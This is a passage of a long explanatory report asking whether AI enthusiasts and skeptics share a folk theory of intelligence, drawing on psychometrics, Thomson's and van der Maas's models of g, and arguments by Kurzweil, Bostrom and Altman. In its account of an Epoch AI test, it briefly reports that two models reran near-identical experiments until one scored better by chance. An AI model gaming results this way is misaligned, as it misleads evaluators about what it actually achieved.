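# Do AI hype and AI dismissal rest on the same folk theory of intelligence?

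## What picture of intelligence are both camps said to share?

Two camps dominate the current argument about artificial intelligence (AI). Enthusiasts hold that AI is, or soon will be, broadly as capable as people or more so, though some welcome this and others dread it. Skeptics hold that AI lacks intelligence, or that its abilities are much overstated. Several writers have argued that one or both camps reason from a folk theory of intelligence, an everyday and usually unstated picture of intelligence as a single, human-like capacity that a system has more or less of. If both camps do, much AI hype and much AI dismissal make the same mistake. This report uses "hype" and "dismissal" to mean ways of arguing, and does not count a bold claim that turns out to be true as hype.

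Most of the dispute concerns language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next and are then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The goal is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has many rival definitions, most of them tied to human ability.

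### An uneven record

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis by working with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. In *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, Dupré (2026) called it almost certainly the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge released it as code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. By the next day more than 175,000 modules had passed formal checks, according to Radar Digital's *Claude and the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

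A month earlier, the research group Epoch AI had published a much poorer result from a test of whether models can make a discovery in AI research itself (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of processor time each, cut them off from the internet, and asked for a new technique for the later stages of training a model. It compared their results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous count that ignores how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models had also rerun near-identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and Epoch excluded those gains. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra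 and Claude Fable 5.1, did better but still did not match the human method, even though they already knew of it from their training data.

The contrast also appears within a single model. According to The Decoder, Fable 5 invented nothing useful in Epoch's test but beat the older GPT-5.5 by 13 points on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics on which GPT-5.5 scored about 75 percent.

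An enthusiast who hears about the Riemann hypothesis may reason like this:

1. Claude helped to prove a theorem that had defeated the best mathematicians for more than 160 years.
2. Whatever enables a mind to do that would enable it to do other hard intellectual work about as well.
3. So Claude is, or soon will be, a match for the best people at nearly everything, AI research included.

A skeptic may start from Epoch's test:

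1. With ample computing time, two leading models could not invent a training method as good as one that people had just invented.
2. Anything with real intelligence would have managed it, or come much closer.
3. So the models have no real intelligence, and their mathematical feats must come from something else, such as a huge memory or tireless search.

Line 2 in each case is the bridging premise, the unstated step needed to get from one success or failure to a verdict on the whole system. Both premises amount to nearly the same conditional, that if intelligence produced the success in mathematics, the same system will also succeed at inventing training methods. The enthusiast accepts that intelligence produced the success and so expects the system to invent training methods, while the skeptic sees that it did poorly at this and concludes that the success didn't come from intelligence. Anyone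 who rejects the conditional can accept both that Claude is extraordinary at proving theorems and that the models Epoch tested were poor at inventing training methods.

Narrower conclusions require less generalisation from a test result, or none. Epoch's test bears directly on whether a model can take a research project from idea to result, and Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they add that progress has been exceptionally fast. But generalising can fail even within AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a study of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR. METR found that capabilities there were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times) and judged that AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. A skeptic who concluded that AI is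 no use in AI research because it cannot invent a training method would have been badly wrong. Enthusiasts can make a similar mistake if they assume that a model with a high score on a general index can do an employee's job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, including the two that top Epoch's general capability index, and none met the standard that Epoch set for an employee.

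### The three assumptions

What would make the bridging premise true? The folk theory offers three assumptions that could do it.

- **Unity assumption:** one underlying capacity produces good performance across very different tasks. If so, the Riemann proof reveals a large supply of something that Claude could spend on any other problem.
- **Single-scale assumption:** all minds and machines have a place on one line from less to more intelligent. If so, a feat beyond the reach of any person puts Claude above people, and a blunder that no person would make puts it below them.
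- **Human-template assumption:** abilities come bundled as they do in people, so one ability, or its absence, reveals the others. An adult who cannot count to ten will not be good at calculus, and the assumption extends that sort of inference to machines.

People usually hold the three assumptions together, but none of them requires the others. Decathletes get a single score and ranking, which do not depend on one capacity underlying both the shot put and the 1,500 metres. Somebody could rank AI models the same way, by fixing weights for a list of tasks, and so hold only the single-scale assumption. Another person might hold only the unity assumption, thinking that in every mind one learning process underlies all its skills, but that the process differs in kind between an octopus, a human being and a language model. That person would not expect a common ranking, or expect tasks that are easy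 for people to be easy for machines.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and a leading critic of AI optimism, comes close to holding the human-template assumption without the other two. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she denies that successes at narrow tasks lie on a line that leads to general intelligence. But she also argues that human intelligence is a strongly integrated system of emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense, and that it is far from clear that anyone could separate these parts. If they are inseparable, a machine's lack of one is evidence about the rest, and this inference requires neither a master capacity nor a ranking. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report that covers a talk by Mitchell on the same theme, adds that such traits may be features that any generally intelligent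 system needs to some degree, rather than quirks of human design. The human-template assumption could therefore turn out to be right. The problem is that in everyday argument people rely on it without noticing, and so don't check it.

### Three strengths of the thesis

"Both camps share a folk theory" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

The claim that both camps share a picture of intelligence can mean that enthusiasts and skeptics actually believe the three assumptions. Researchers could test this by asking them, or by watching how they generalise. For example, if members of both camps were told that a model had failed at one task, and both then lowered their expectations of it on unrelated tasks, as they would for a person, that would support the claim. A prominent member of either camp who expressly rejects the assumptions is evidence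 against it, at least for that person.

The claim that both camps rest on this picture can instead mean that particular arguments on both sides fail without it. A reader can test this by removing the assumption from an argument and checking whether the conclusion still follows, perhaps with the help of another premise that is easier to defend. For instance, an enthusiast who extrapolates from several years of improvement at research tasks doesn't need to assume that skill at mathematics carries over to research, though the extrapolation may fail for other reasons. This test doesn't show what people believe, since someone may rely on the single-scale assumption in a hurried op-ed and disown it when a critic points it out, while someone else may believe the whole folk theory and still argue only from task-by-task evidence.

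The thesis can also mean merely that both camps use the word "intelligence", which is true but not very interesting unless the whole quarrel is about the word. Mitchell quotes a 1976 critique in which the computer scientist Drew McDermott told researchers who had named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" to rename it "G0034" and see if they could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. A decent way to test "intelligence" similarly is to ask both camps to forecast, without using the word, which tasks next year's models will do, such as whether one of them will invent a training method as good as the human one. The quarrel is verbal if the forecasts agree and factual if they still differ.

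### Who has made the charge

The charge was at first made only against enthusiasts. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in 2017, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that people who expect AI to overtake humanity think of intelligence as if it were loudness, a single quantity that can keep rising past the human level. Kelly said that no measurement exists that could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. Squirrels remember where they left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but are less intelligent in other ways. Kelly also denied that human minds are general-purpose, arguing that they evolved to survive on one planet and that a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

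That conclusion goes too far. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on the blog of Princeton's technology policy center (CITP), uses baseball to show why. Playing center field takes many separate skills, but every major-league center fielder is better than the post's author at all of them, so it is meaningful to call them better center fielders. One system could likewise outdo people on every dimension of intelligence, whether or not those dimensions reduce to one. But the reply works only when a system is better on every dimension. For a mixed record like the one from the autumn of 2026, Kelly's objection to a simple ranking still applies. Kelly's skepticism about superhuman AI also complicates the claim that both camps share a belief in a single scale, because it rests on rejecting that scale.

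In 2021 Mitchell set out to explain why AI research keeps swinging between excessive optimism and disappointment. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon, for example, predicted in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a man can do. Mitchell blamed four fallacies. The first is that narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence, so that any advance counts as a first step. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. The second is that what is hard for people is hard for machines, which leads people to overrate a victory at the board game Go. The third is being misled by "wishful mnemonics", McDermott's term for human words that overstate what machines can do. When a benchmark has "reading comprehension" in its name, for instance, a high score looks like the ability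 to read. The fourth is that intelligence is all in the brain, so that enough computing power with the right software would produce it without a body or emotions.

The continuum fallacy combines the unity and single-scale assumptions, while the mistake about hard tasks and the wishful mnemonics both draw on the human template. The idea that intelligence is all in the brain does not rest on any of these three assumptions. Mitchell answers it with the argument about inseparable parts, which itself tends to treat human intelligence as the template. The paper is partly dated, since it lists carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines, but the fallacies are errors of inference and do not depend on that list. Mitchell has not since joined the enthusiasts. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell describes AI as a form of "alien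 intelligence", a phrase Kelly also used, and argues that science lacks adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

The charge was extended to skeptics only in February 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* by Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside. Building on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against what they call the linear model, which gives all intelligent beings at least a rough place on one scale. The model lets people talk of narrow AI, human-level AGI and superintelligence as points on that scale. They point out that talk of an "intelligence explosion" also needs the model, because a curve that shoots upward must have a single quantity on its vertical axis.

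Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that "human level" is a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled mark on the scale. It shifts as machines improve. Chess, for example, counted as a pinnacle of intellect until machines mastered it. It is vague because nobody knows how to weigh one set of strengths and weaknesses against another. In a made-up example, an AI model scores 9 out of 10 at proving theorems and 2 at inventing methods, while a person scores 5 and 6. With equal weights, both average 5.5. If theorems get 60% of the weight, the model wins by 6.2 to 5.4, but if they get 40%, the person wins by 5.6 to 4.8. The scores don't show which weights are right. To question the principle behind the mark, Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why the standard should be people, who have tiny working memories and are slow at arithmetic, rather than apes, which presumably have general intelligence and are bad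 at spelling.

They concede that a single measurable capacity behind performance in many domains would partly solve these problems, since researchers could measure it instead of arguing over weights, but they doubt that it exists. Seeing objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, and they find no good reason to think it draws on the same capacity as solving verbal puzzles. They rely on the psychologist Howard Gardner, who holds that people have a variety of specific intellectual predispositions. This is the weakest part of their case, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Their point about IQ tests is stronger. Language models can score above the human average on these tests, and no sensible person concludes from this that AGI has arrived. Whatever an IQ score indicates about a person's wider abilities, the link was found in humans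 and may not hold in machines.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel replace the linear model of intelligence with a many-dimensional one. They conclude that skeptics cannot justifiably treat a bizarre failure on one task, or a small range of tasks, as evidence against a system's general intelligence, and that boosters cannot treat success on one test as evidence of a broadly human-like set of abilities. In reply to skeptics who emphasize images that fool a classifier but not people, they point out that optical illusions fool nearly everyone, and nobody takes this as proof that people lack general intelligence.

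This is good evidence that some arguments on both sides depend on the folk theory, but weaker evidence that both camps believe it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote two enthusiasts, the futurist Ray Kurzweil on narrow AI broadening until it reaches human flexibility, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom on machines that climb from below the "human baseline" to far above it. They have no such quotations from skeptics, and write only that linear assumptions are "likely implicit" in some critics' dismissals. A skeptic could also take a strange failure as a clue to how the system gets its other answers, perhaps by matching surface patterns where a person would use a concept. That argument is about mechanism and does not depend on a single scale of intelligence.

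## Where does the picture come from, and does psychology support it?

The charge against both camps assumes that there is an everyday picture of intelligence. Psychologists have studied what ordinary people mean by the word and whether one capacity underlies all of a person's mental skills. Nearly all of this work is about humans.

### What laypeople mean by intelligence

Robert Sternberg, then a psychologist at Yale, and three colleagues published the best-known study in 1981. Sternberg's 1980 technical report, *People's Conceptions of Intelligence*, describes its three experiments. In the first, the researchers approached people in a college library, a supermarket and a railway station, and asked them to list behaviours typical of intelligence, academic intelligence, everyday intelligence or unintelligence. In the second, experts and laypeople rated the listed behaviours, and the laypeople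 also rated their own intelligence and took an IQ test. In the third, laypeople read descriptions of fictitious people and judged how intelligent each one was. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Who is brightest -- and sometimes best?*, 140 experts and 186 laypeople took part.

The laypeople's ratings fell into three clusters: practical problem-solving ability, verbal ability and social competence (Sternberg, 1985, *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*). The first includes reasoning logically and seeing all aspects of a problem, the second speaking clearly and conversing well, and the third accepting others for what they are and admitting mistakes. The experts' clusters were similar, but the experts put more weight on reading and verbal fluency, and the laypeople on practical problem-solving.

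This picture of intelligence, in which admitting a mistake counts alongside logical reasoning, differs from the folk theory because it doesn't look like a belief in one underlying capacity. But the participants did combine the parts into a single judgment. They had a prototype of the ideally intelligent person and judged others by how closely they resembled it, which is a matter of degree. That is roughly the single-scale assumption without the unity assumption, as in the decathlon.

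The prototype is also a person. A chatbot that speaks clearly and converses well matches the prototype's verbal part very closely, so a user who judges by resemblance may credit the chatbot with the other parts too. That user would be making the human-template assumption. This is only a guess, because Sternberg's participants were asked only about people.

People also don't expect someone with one mental virtue to have all the others. In the 1985 study, Sternberg asked professors of art, business, philosophy and physics, and a group of laypeople, how typical various behaviours were of an ideally intelligent, creative or wise person. In most groups, behaviours rated as typical of intelligence tended to be rated as typical of wisdom too, while the link with creativity was weaker. The business professors tended to rate behaviours that were more typical of creativity as less typical of wisdom.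 The samples were small (30 laypeople, all from New Haven, did the ratings), and most of the professors who received a questionnaire didn't return it.

### One folk theory or several?

The picture changes a good deal outside the United States, according to research reviewed in *Human Abilities* (Sternberg and Kaufman, 1998). Chewa adults in Zambia emphasize cooperation, obedience and social responsibility when they describe an intelligent child. In Zimbabwe the word for intelligence, *ngware*, means being prudent and cautious, especially in social relationships. Western psychologists and laypeople tend to prize quick thinking, whereas people in some other cultures are suspicious of work done quickly. Taiwanese conceptions of intelligence had five components: a general cognitive ability much like the one that Western tests measure, understanding other people, understanding oneself, knowing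 when to assert oneself intellectually, and knowing when to hold back.

Conceptions of intelligence also differ within a single city. In San José, California, Latino parents emphasized social competence, while Asian and Anglo parents, like the teachers, emphasized cognitive skills. The more closely a group's parents shared the teachers' conception, the better its children did at school, with no exceptions among the groups. Sternberg and Kaufman attribute this to teachers rewarding children who learned the teachers' idea of intelligence at home.

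In *Street Smarts*, the philosopher Devin Curry (2021) argues that all these everyday conceptions treat intelligence as being comparatively good at solving intellectual problems that the person making the judgment thinks are worth solving. People everywhere judge intelligence by comparing a person with others, but they differ on which problems are worth solving.

Curry's main example is Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko's study in Usenge, a village in Kenya where more than 95% of the children had parasitic illnesses. The children treated themselves and others with herbal medicines, and the researchers tested how well they knew and could apply these remedies. Their scores did not correlate with their scores on a test of abstract reasoning, and correlated negatively with their vocabulary scores in English, the language of their schooling. Many families saw little use in school, and some people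 refused to take on bookish children as apprentices. An American teacher might therefore call a child unintelligent while the child's uncle calls the same child smart. On Curry's account both are right, because each describes a real pattern in what the child can do, measured against different problems.

So there are several folk theories of intelligence, which share only a thin core. The core includes something like a ranking, but that ranking depends on who chooses the problems, whereas the single-scale assumption puts all minds and machines on one universal line. The core does not include the unity assumption. Curry thinks that people who call someone smart are not speculating about mechanisms in the head. This is a philosopher's reading of everyday practice, not a survey result, and some people plainly do speculate about mechanisms. But the cross-cultural evidence makes it unlikely that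 belief in one master capacity is a human universal. The three-part folk theory that critics find in arguments about AI looks more like a local product with a history.

### The history of ranking by intelligence

In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Stephen Cave (2020), a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, traces that history to ancient Greece. Plato wanted philosophers to rule because of their mental gifts. His pupil Aristotle went further and used differences in reason to justify ranking men above women, masters above slaves and human beings above other animals. This ranking applied the single-scale assumption to people and animals together, and it served to defend the social arrangements of the day.

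The idea did not dominate the next two thousand years. Christian thinkers valued piety above cleverness, and kings claimed their thrones by descent or divine right. Cave dates its revival to the seventeenth century and after, when republicans wanted an aristocracy of talent to replace one of birth, and European empires wanted a justification for conquest. Scholars ranked races by mental ability and then looked for numbers to support the ranking. They first tried measuring skulls, which failed. In 1869 the English scientist Francis Galton, who also coined the word "eugenics", argued in *Hereditary Genius* that mental ability was inherited and determined success in life. English speakers had rarely used the word "intelligence" until about then.

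The French psychologist Alfred Binet introduced the first modern intelligence test in 1905 to find schoolchildren who needed extra help. He did not think it measured intelligence. The test combined many different tasks into one score, and Binet and a colleague wrote that it hardly mattered what the tasks were as long as there were plenty of them. American psychologists, several of them active eugenicists, made much larger claims for the test. Henry Goddard, who translated it, stated the unity assumption as a finding when he told an audience at Princeton that human conduct depends chiefly on "a unitary mental process which we call intelligence". During the First World War, psychologists tested 1.75 million American recruits. One of them, Carl Brigham, used the data to rank races. His analysis helped bring about stricter immigration laws before he admitted that it was baseless.

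According to Curry's *On IQ and other sciencey descriptions of minds*, ordinary people learned the idea from the tests. College admissions, school placement and the publicity of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, taught them to equate intelligence with IQ and to cultivate whatever the tests rewarded. Sternberg had pointed out that scientists' theories of intelligence grow partly out of the informal theories they already hold. If both are right, psychologists and the public influenced each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the idea than it seems.

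The theory's ugly history doesn't make it false. Cave explicitly takes no side on the science of general intelligence, and the finding it rests on has held up very well.

### Spearman's finding

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that students who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Researchers have since found that scores on many kinds of mental test, including vocabulary, arithmetic, pattern-matching and memory, correlate positively with one another. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold.

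A correlation runs from −1 to 1. At 0, one score carries no information about the other, and at 1, one score determines the other exactly. To summarise a table of correlations, statisticians can compute its first principal component, the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation between people. If ten tests all have a correlation of r with each other, the first component accounts for (1 + 9r)/10 of the total variance. This share is 10% with no correlation, no more than any single test contributes, and 100% with perfect correlation. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that it is typically 40 to 60% in human tests. For ten equally correlated tests, that range corresponds to correlations between 0.33 and 0.56.

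This general factor is known as g. Spearman invented a closely related technique, factor analysis, to extract it, and believed that g measured a kind of mental energy that powers all rational thought. Hardly anyone disputes that one number summarises people's test scores well. But this is easy to confuse with the claim the unity assumption requires, which is that one capacity inside each person causes the scores. Krakauer calls the statistical summary psychometric g and the supposed cause psychological g.

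An index can be an excellent summary without causing anything. Sociologists compute socioeconomic status from income, education and occupation, and it predicts a great deal, including health. A pay rise lifts the index, but nobody thinks the index caused the pay rise. We can't tell from the correlations alone whether g is like this or more like a fever that produces several symptoms at once.

### How a general factor can arise without a general capacity

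The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a positive manifold doesn't require any general capacity. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small elements, and a separate coin toss decides whether a person has each one. Each test draws on a random 500 of them, and a person's score is how many of those 500 they have.

Any two tests will then share about 250 elements, since half of the elements in one will also be in the other. The correlation between scores built this way is the number of shared elements divided by the number in each test, which is 250/500, or 0.5. If ten such tests all correlate with each other at about 0.5, the first component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 55% of the variance, and each of the other nine accounts for 5%. A psychologist who saw only the scores would find a strong general factor, in the middle of the range for human tests, even though nothing in this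 mind is general. No element affects every test except by luck, and having one element doesn't make a person more likely to have another.

Someone who happens to have 540 of the 1,000 elements will tend to do well on most tests, so a defender of g could call that total the person's general intelligence. The total is real, but it is a count of the elements and doesn't produce them. Giving someone one more element would raise their scores on about half the tests by one point each and wouldn't change the rest.

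Thomson's elements are abstract, and nobody has identified them in a brain. Real tests also don't sample the mind at random. The model shows that g could exist without a general capacity, but not that the mind works this way.

In Thomson's model the elements never affect one another. In 2006 Han van der Maas, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, and colleagues proposed a model in which they do. A child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, for instance, and reading then enlarges the vocabulary. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues suggest that helpful interactions of this kind during development produce the positive manifold, and they call this mutualism. The equation comes from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another:

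dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + (aᵢxᵢ/Kᵢ) · Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ  (summed over every j other than i)

Here xᵢ is the current level of one mental process, such as vocabulary, and the left-hand side is how fast it is growing. The constant aᵢ is its growth rate, and Kᵢ is the level it would reach on its own, given the person's genes and surroundings. The first term on the right describes growth that slows as xᵢ approaches Kᵢ. The second adds the growth due to the other processes, where Mᵢⱼ is how strongly process j boosts process i. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each process ends up above Kᵢ by an amount that depends on the others.

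With two processes and M = 0.25 in both directions, both settle at about 10.7 if both limits are 8. If the first limit is 12 instead, the second process settles at 11.7, although its own limit is still 8. Across many people whose two limits are unrelated, the final levels correlate at 0.47. With ten processes, much weaker help produces a similar correlation. When every M is 0.075 and the limits are unrelated and equally variable, each pair correlates at about 0.50, and the first component again accounts for 55% of the variance.

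Mutualism and Thomson's model thus produce the same general factor through quite different mechanisms, and a single real capacity on which every test depended equally would produce it too. In mutualism, g is an index with no causal role. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014), in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously*, conclude that if the mutualism model is accurate, there is no point in looking for g in the genes or the brain.

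The psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway make a third proposal, process overlap theory. They hold that each test uses several processes, some specific to material such as words or shapes, and others that many tests need, such as keeping attention on the task. The widely needed processes act as bottlenecks, so a weakness in one lowers scores on many tests. This is closer to the folk theory than Thomson's model is, because a few processes matter nearly everywhere, though none of them is g.

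These models also give critics of the unity assumption a better argument than the one Chilson and Schwitzgebel borrowed from Howard Gardner. Critics who rely on Thomson or van der Maas can accept the positive manifold and still deny that a single capacity causes it.

### The case for a real g

Many researchers believe in a causal g anyway, and they have serious evidence, including the stability of the general factor across different tests. According to research that Krakauer cites, when independent teams build different batteries of tests, meant to measure different abilities, the resulting general factors correlate with one another at more than 0.95. A natural conclusion is that all the batteries measure the same thing.

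Thomson's model gives nearly the same result, however. If each test draws on a random half of the 1,000 elements, the totals of two separate ten-test batteries correlate at 0.91, and those of two twenty-test batteries at 0.95. The totals agree because all the tests sample the same pool. The stability of g across batteries is good evidence that it isn't an artifact of a particular test, but it doesn't show whether the batteries measure one capacity or sample many.

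The other main support is that IQ scores predict how people do outside the test. They correlate with education, income and health, and with how well people cope with everyday tasks such as banking and reading a timetable. g is probably the best single psychological predictor of job performance, with the possible exception of conscientiousness. After the pandemic, MIT began requiring admission test scores again because they helped predict which applicants would do well there.

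Curry replies that testmakers dropped tests that correlated poorly with the other tests or with success in life, so the remaining tests were bound to correlate well with both. Curry adds that schools and employers select people by their test scores, so high scores partly cause the success they predict. Both points should lower estimates of how much g explains. But they can't explain g away, because Spearman found positive correlations between ordinary school subjects before anyone had selected tests this way, and Curry accepts that the pattern is real. Researchers have also reported a general factor in mice, where selection by schools and employers can't be the cause.

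Predictive power doesn't show whether general intelligence is a cause or an index. If a job draws on many of Thomson's elements, a count of the elements each person has will predict how well they do it.

Finding the capacity itself would be more decisive. Sternberg and Kaufman report some attempts to do so. In one task, people see two lines for a fraction of a second and say which is longer. The time they need correlates with IQ at a magnitude of about 0.4, which accounts for 16% of the variance. One team found a similar correlation between IQ and the speed of nerve signals in the arm, but a later attempt to replicate it failed. The most promising candidate is working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, which correlates strongly with performance on tests of abstract reasoning. Curry doubts that g is part of the mind's machinery but allows that working memory may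 contribute to every variety of intelligence. If it did, the unity assumption would be at least partly right about people.

Changes in IQ scores over time are hard to reconcile with the simple view that one capacity, g, causes performance on all the tests. Average scores rose greatly from one generation to the next during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Scores on analogies and pattern-matching rose enormously, but those on vocabulary, arithmetic and general knowledge rose only a little. If the underlying capacity had grown, the gains should have been more even. Defenders of g can answer that the gains were in particular skills, not in g. But then two people from different generations can differ widely in IQ without a corresponding difference in g, so IQ is a poor guide to the g it is supposed to measure.

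Even if g is a real capacity, it covers only part of what Sternberg's laypeople meant by intelligence. They counted social competence as a third of it. Curry cites research in which g had modest correlations with creativity and judgment, and none with prudence, social intelligence or self-regulation.

### From differences between people to the structure of a mind

Even if working memory or something else turns out to cause the positive manifold, that would explain why people differ from one another, which is a separate question from how any one mind works. For example, good typists tend to be both faster and more accurate than bad ones, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. Someone who used the comparison between typists to infer how speed affects one typist's accuracy would get it backwards.

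Factor analysis can also miss a general capacity because it detects only what varies between people. Every mental test depends on oxygen reaching the brain, but everyone who takes the tests has enough, so oxygen adds nothing to the correlations. A capacity that all people had to the same degree would likewise leave no trace in g, however important it was. Thomson's model shows that g can also appear when there is no general capacity. Psychologists have long studied general mechanisms and individual differences in largely separate fields, and van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* that joining these fields will take models of the mechanisms themselves.

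The human-template assumption is less reliable than it sounds, even for predicting what individual people can do. Suppose that two tests correlate at 0.5 and that scores follow a bell curve. Of the people who score one standard deviation above average on the first test, higher than 84% of the population, 28% will score below average on the second. Predicting that a person who is good at one thing will be good at another should be right more often than not, but it will be wrong quite often.

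We don't know how well a machine's score on one test predicts its score on another until someone measures it. The correlation between two tests depends on who or what takes them as well as on the tests. In Thomson's model, people's scores on two tests correlate at 0.5 because people use 250 of the same elements for both. Machines that used unrelated methods for the two tests might show no correlation, and machines that used one method for both might show a correlation close to 1. We can't infer from human data which to expect. In people, a large vocabulary is a fair sign of reasoning ability partly because the same schooling and years of reading helped produce both, but a language model acquires its vocabulary differently.

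Goddard's "unitary mental process" is therefore still a disputed hypothesis about people, and it is untested for AI. Krakauer and others have found a general factor in AI models' benchmark scores too, and some definitions of AGI take their list of abilities directly from human test theory. But a general factor among AI models needs a separate explanation, since the models did not get their abilities by growing up.

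## Do the enthusiasts' arguments depend on it?

Psychologists still dispute whether one capacity underlies a person's abilities, so an argument that assumes such a capacity in machines starts from a weak premise. Not all enthusiasts argue this way. Some of their best-known arguments fail without the folk theory, but others would work without it if they drew a more modest conclusion.

### The ladder from narrow AI to superintelligence

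Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to popularise this argument:

1. Machines already outperform people at some narrow tasks, and the list keeps growing.
2. As the list grows, machines move up a line that runs from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence.
3. Nothing about the human position on that line would make machines stop there.
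4. So machines will reach the human level and then pass it.

Line 2 contains the single-scale assumption. It also contains the unity assumption, because a growing list of separate skills is not the same as one growing general skill.

Bostrom's own book supplies most of an enthusiast's argument that doesn't depend on line 2. It defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and this definition requires no common scale. Bostrom also warns that if we learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do, since it might have special-purpose methods for IQ questions and little else. An enthusiast can therefore argue one domain at a time. There is no obvious reason why human performance should be the ceiling in any domain, so machines may eventually surpass people in all of them.

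This version is much less specific about timing. On the ladder, a machine that reaches the human level reaches it in every domain, and superintelligence is the next rung. If machines reach the human level in each domain separately, the dates may be far apart. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but it took another 19 years for one to beat a top player at Go, another board game. Enthusiasts who expect machines to match humans in the remaining domains at about the same time usually appeal to an intelligence explosion, in which machines that are good at AI research rapidly improve themselves at everything else.

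Kurzweil measured progress in computing power. He estimated that matching the human brain would take about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and predicted that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all the human intelligence that existed when he wrote. Calculations per second form a single scale, but a supercomputer that forecasts the weather is very high on it and can't hold a conversation. Kurzweil knew that hardware was not enough, and expected engineers to get the software by reverse-engineering the brain. If they had, the human-template assumption would have been reasonable, since a working copy of a brain would probably have the usual human bundle of abilities. But engineers made language models by training them on text, so this reason for the assumption doesn't apply to them, even if Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, turns out to be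 about right.

### Intelligence as a quantity that money buys

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describes intelligence as something companies can buy more of. In *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) writes that an AI model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, chiefly computing power and data. On this formula, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. He adds that steady increases in intelligence bring super-exponential increases in economic value, so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

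This looks like a very strong form of the single-scale assumption, in which intelligence even has units. But Altman doesn't say how to measure it. The scaling laws that he relies on concern a model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text, averaged over a large sample. Loss L falls as computing power C rises, approximately according to

L = (C₀/C)^α

where C₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to the data. Taking logarithms gives −log L = α log C + a constant. Anyone who defines intelligence as −log L therefore gets a version of Altman's formula automatically. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues put α at about 0.05, which means that ten times the computing power reduces the loss by about 11%.

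Loss is an average, so it can rank models without measuring any single capacity, just as points rank decathletes. Suppose half of the sample is recipes and half is mathematical proofs, and a model's loss is 2 on each. An 11% improvement brings the average down to 1.78. The formula is the same whether the model improves equally on both or goes from 2 to 1.56 on proofs and learns nothing new about recipes.

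Altman's conclusion about investment is easier to defend than the formula, because it can be stated without mentioning intelligence. Suppose every tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of intelligence, and each added unit multiplies economic value by more than the last. Then each tenfold increase in resources multiplies value by more than the last. This claim about returns on investment may be false, but economists could check it without a theory of intelligence.

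Other parts of the essay do need the folk theory. Altman expects a future software agent to be great at some things and surprisingly bad at others, which conflicts with the human-template assumption. But he then asks readers to think of the agent as a junior coworker and to imagine a million of them. A million junior employees can cover for one another's weaknesses, whereas a million copies of one model mostly share the same ones. Altman also predicts that anyone in 2035 should be able to command "the intellectual capacity equivalent to everyone in 2025". That prediction makes sense only if intellectual capacity can be added up across minds, and the scaling laws give no reason to think it can.

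### From exam results to general intelligence

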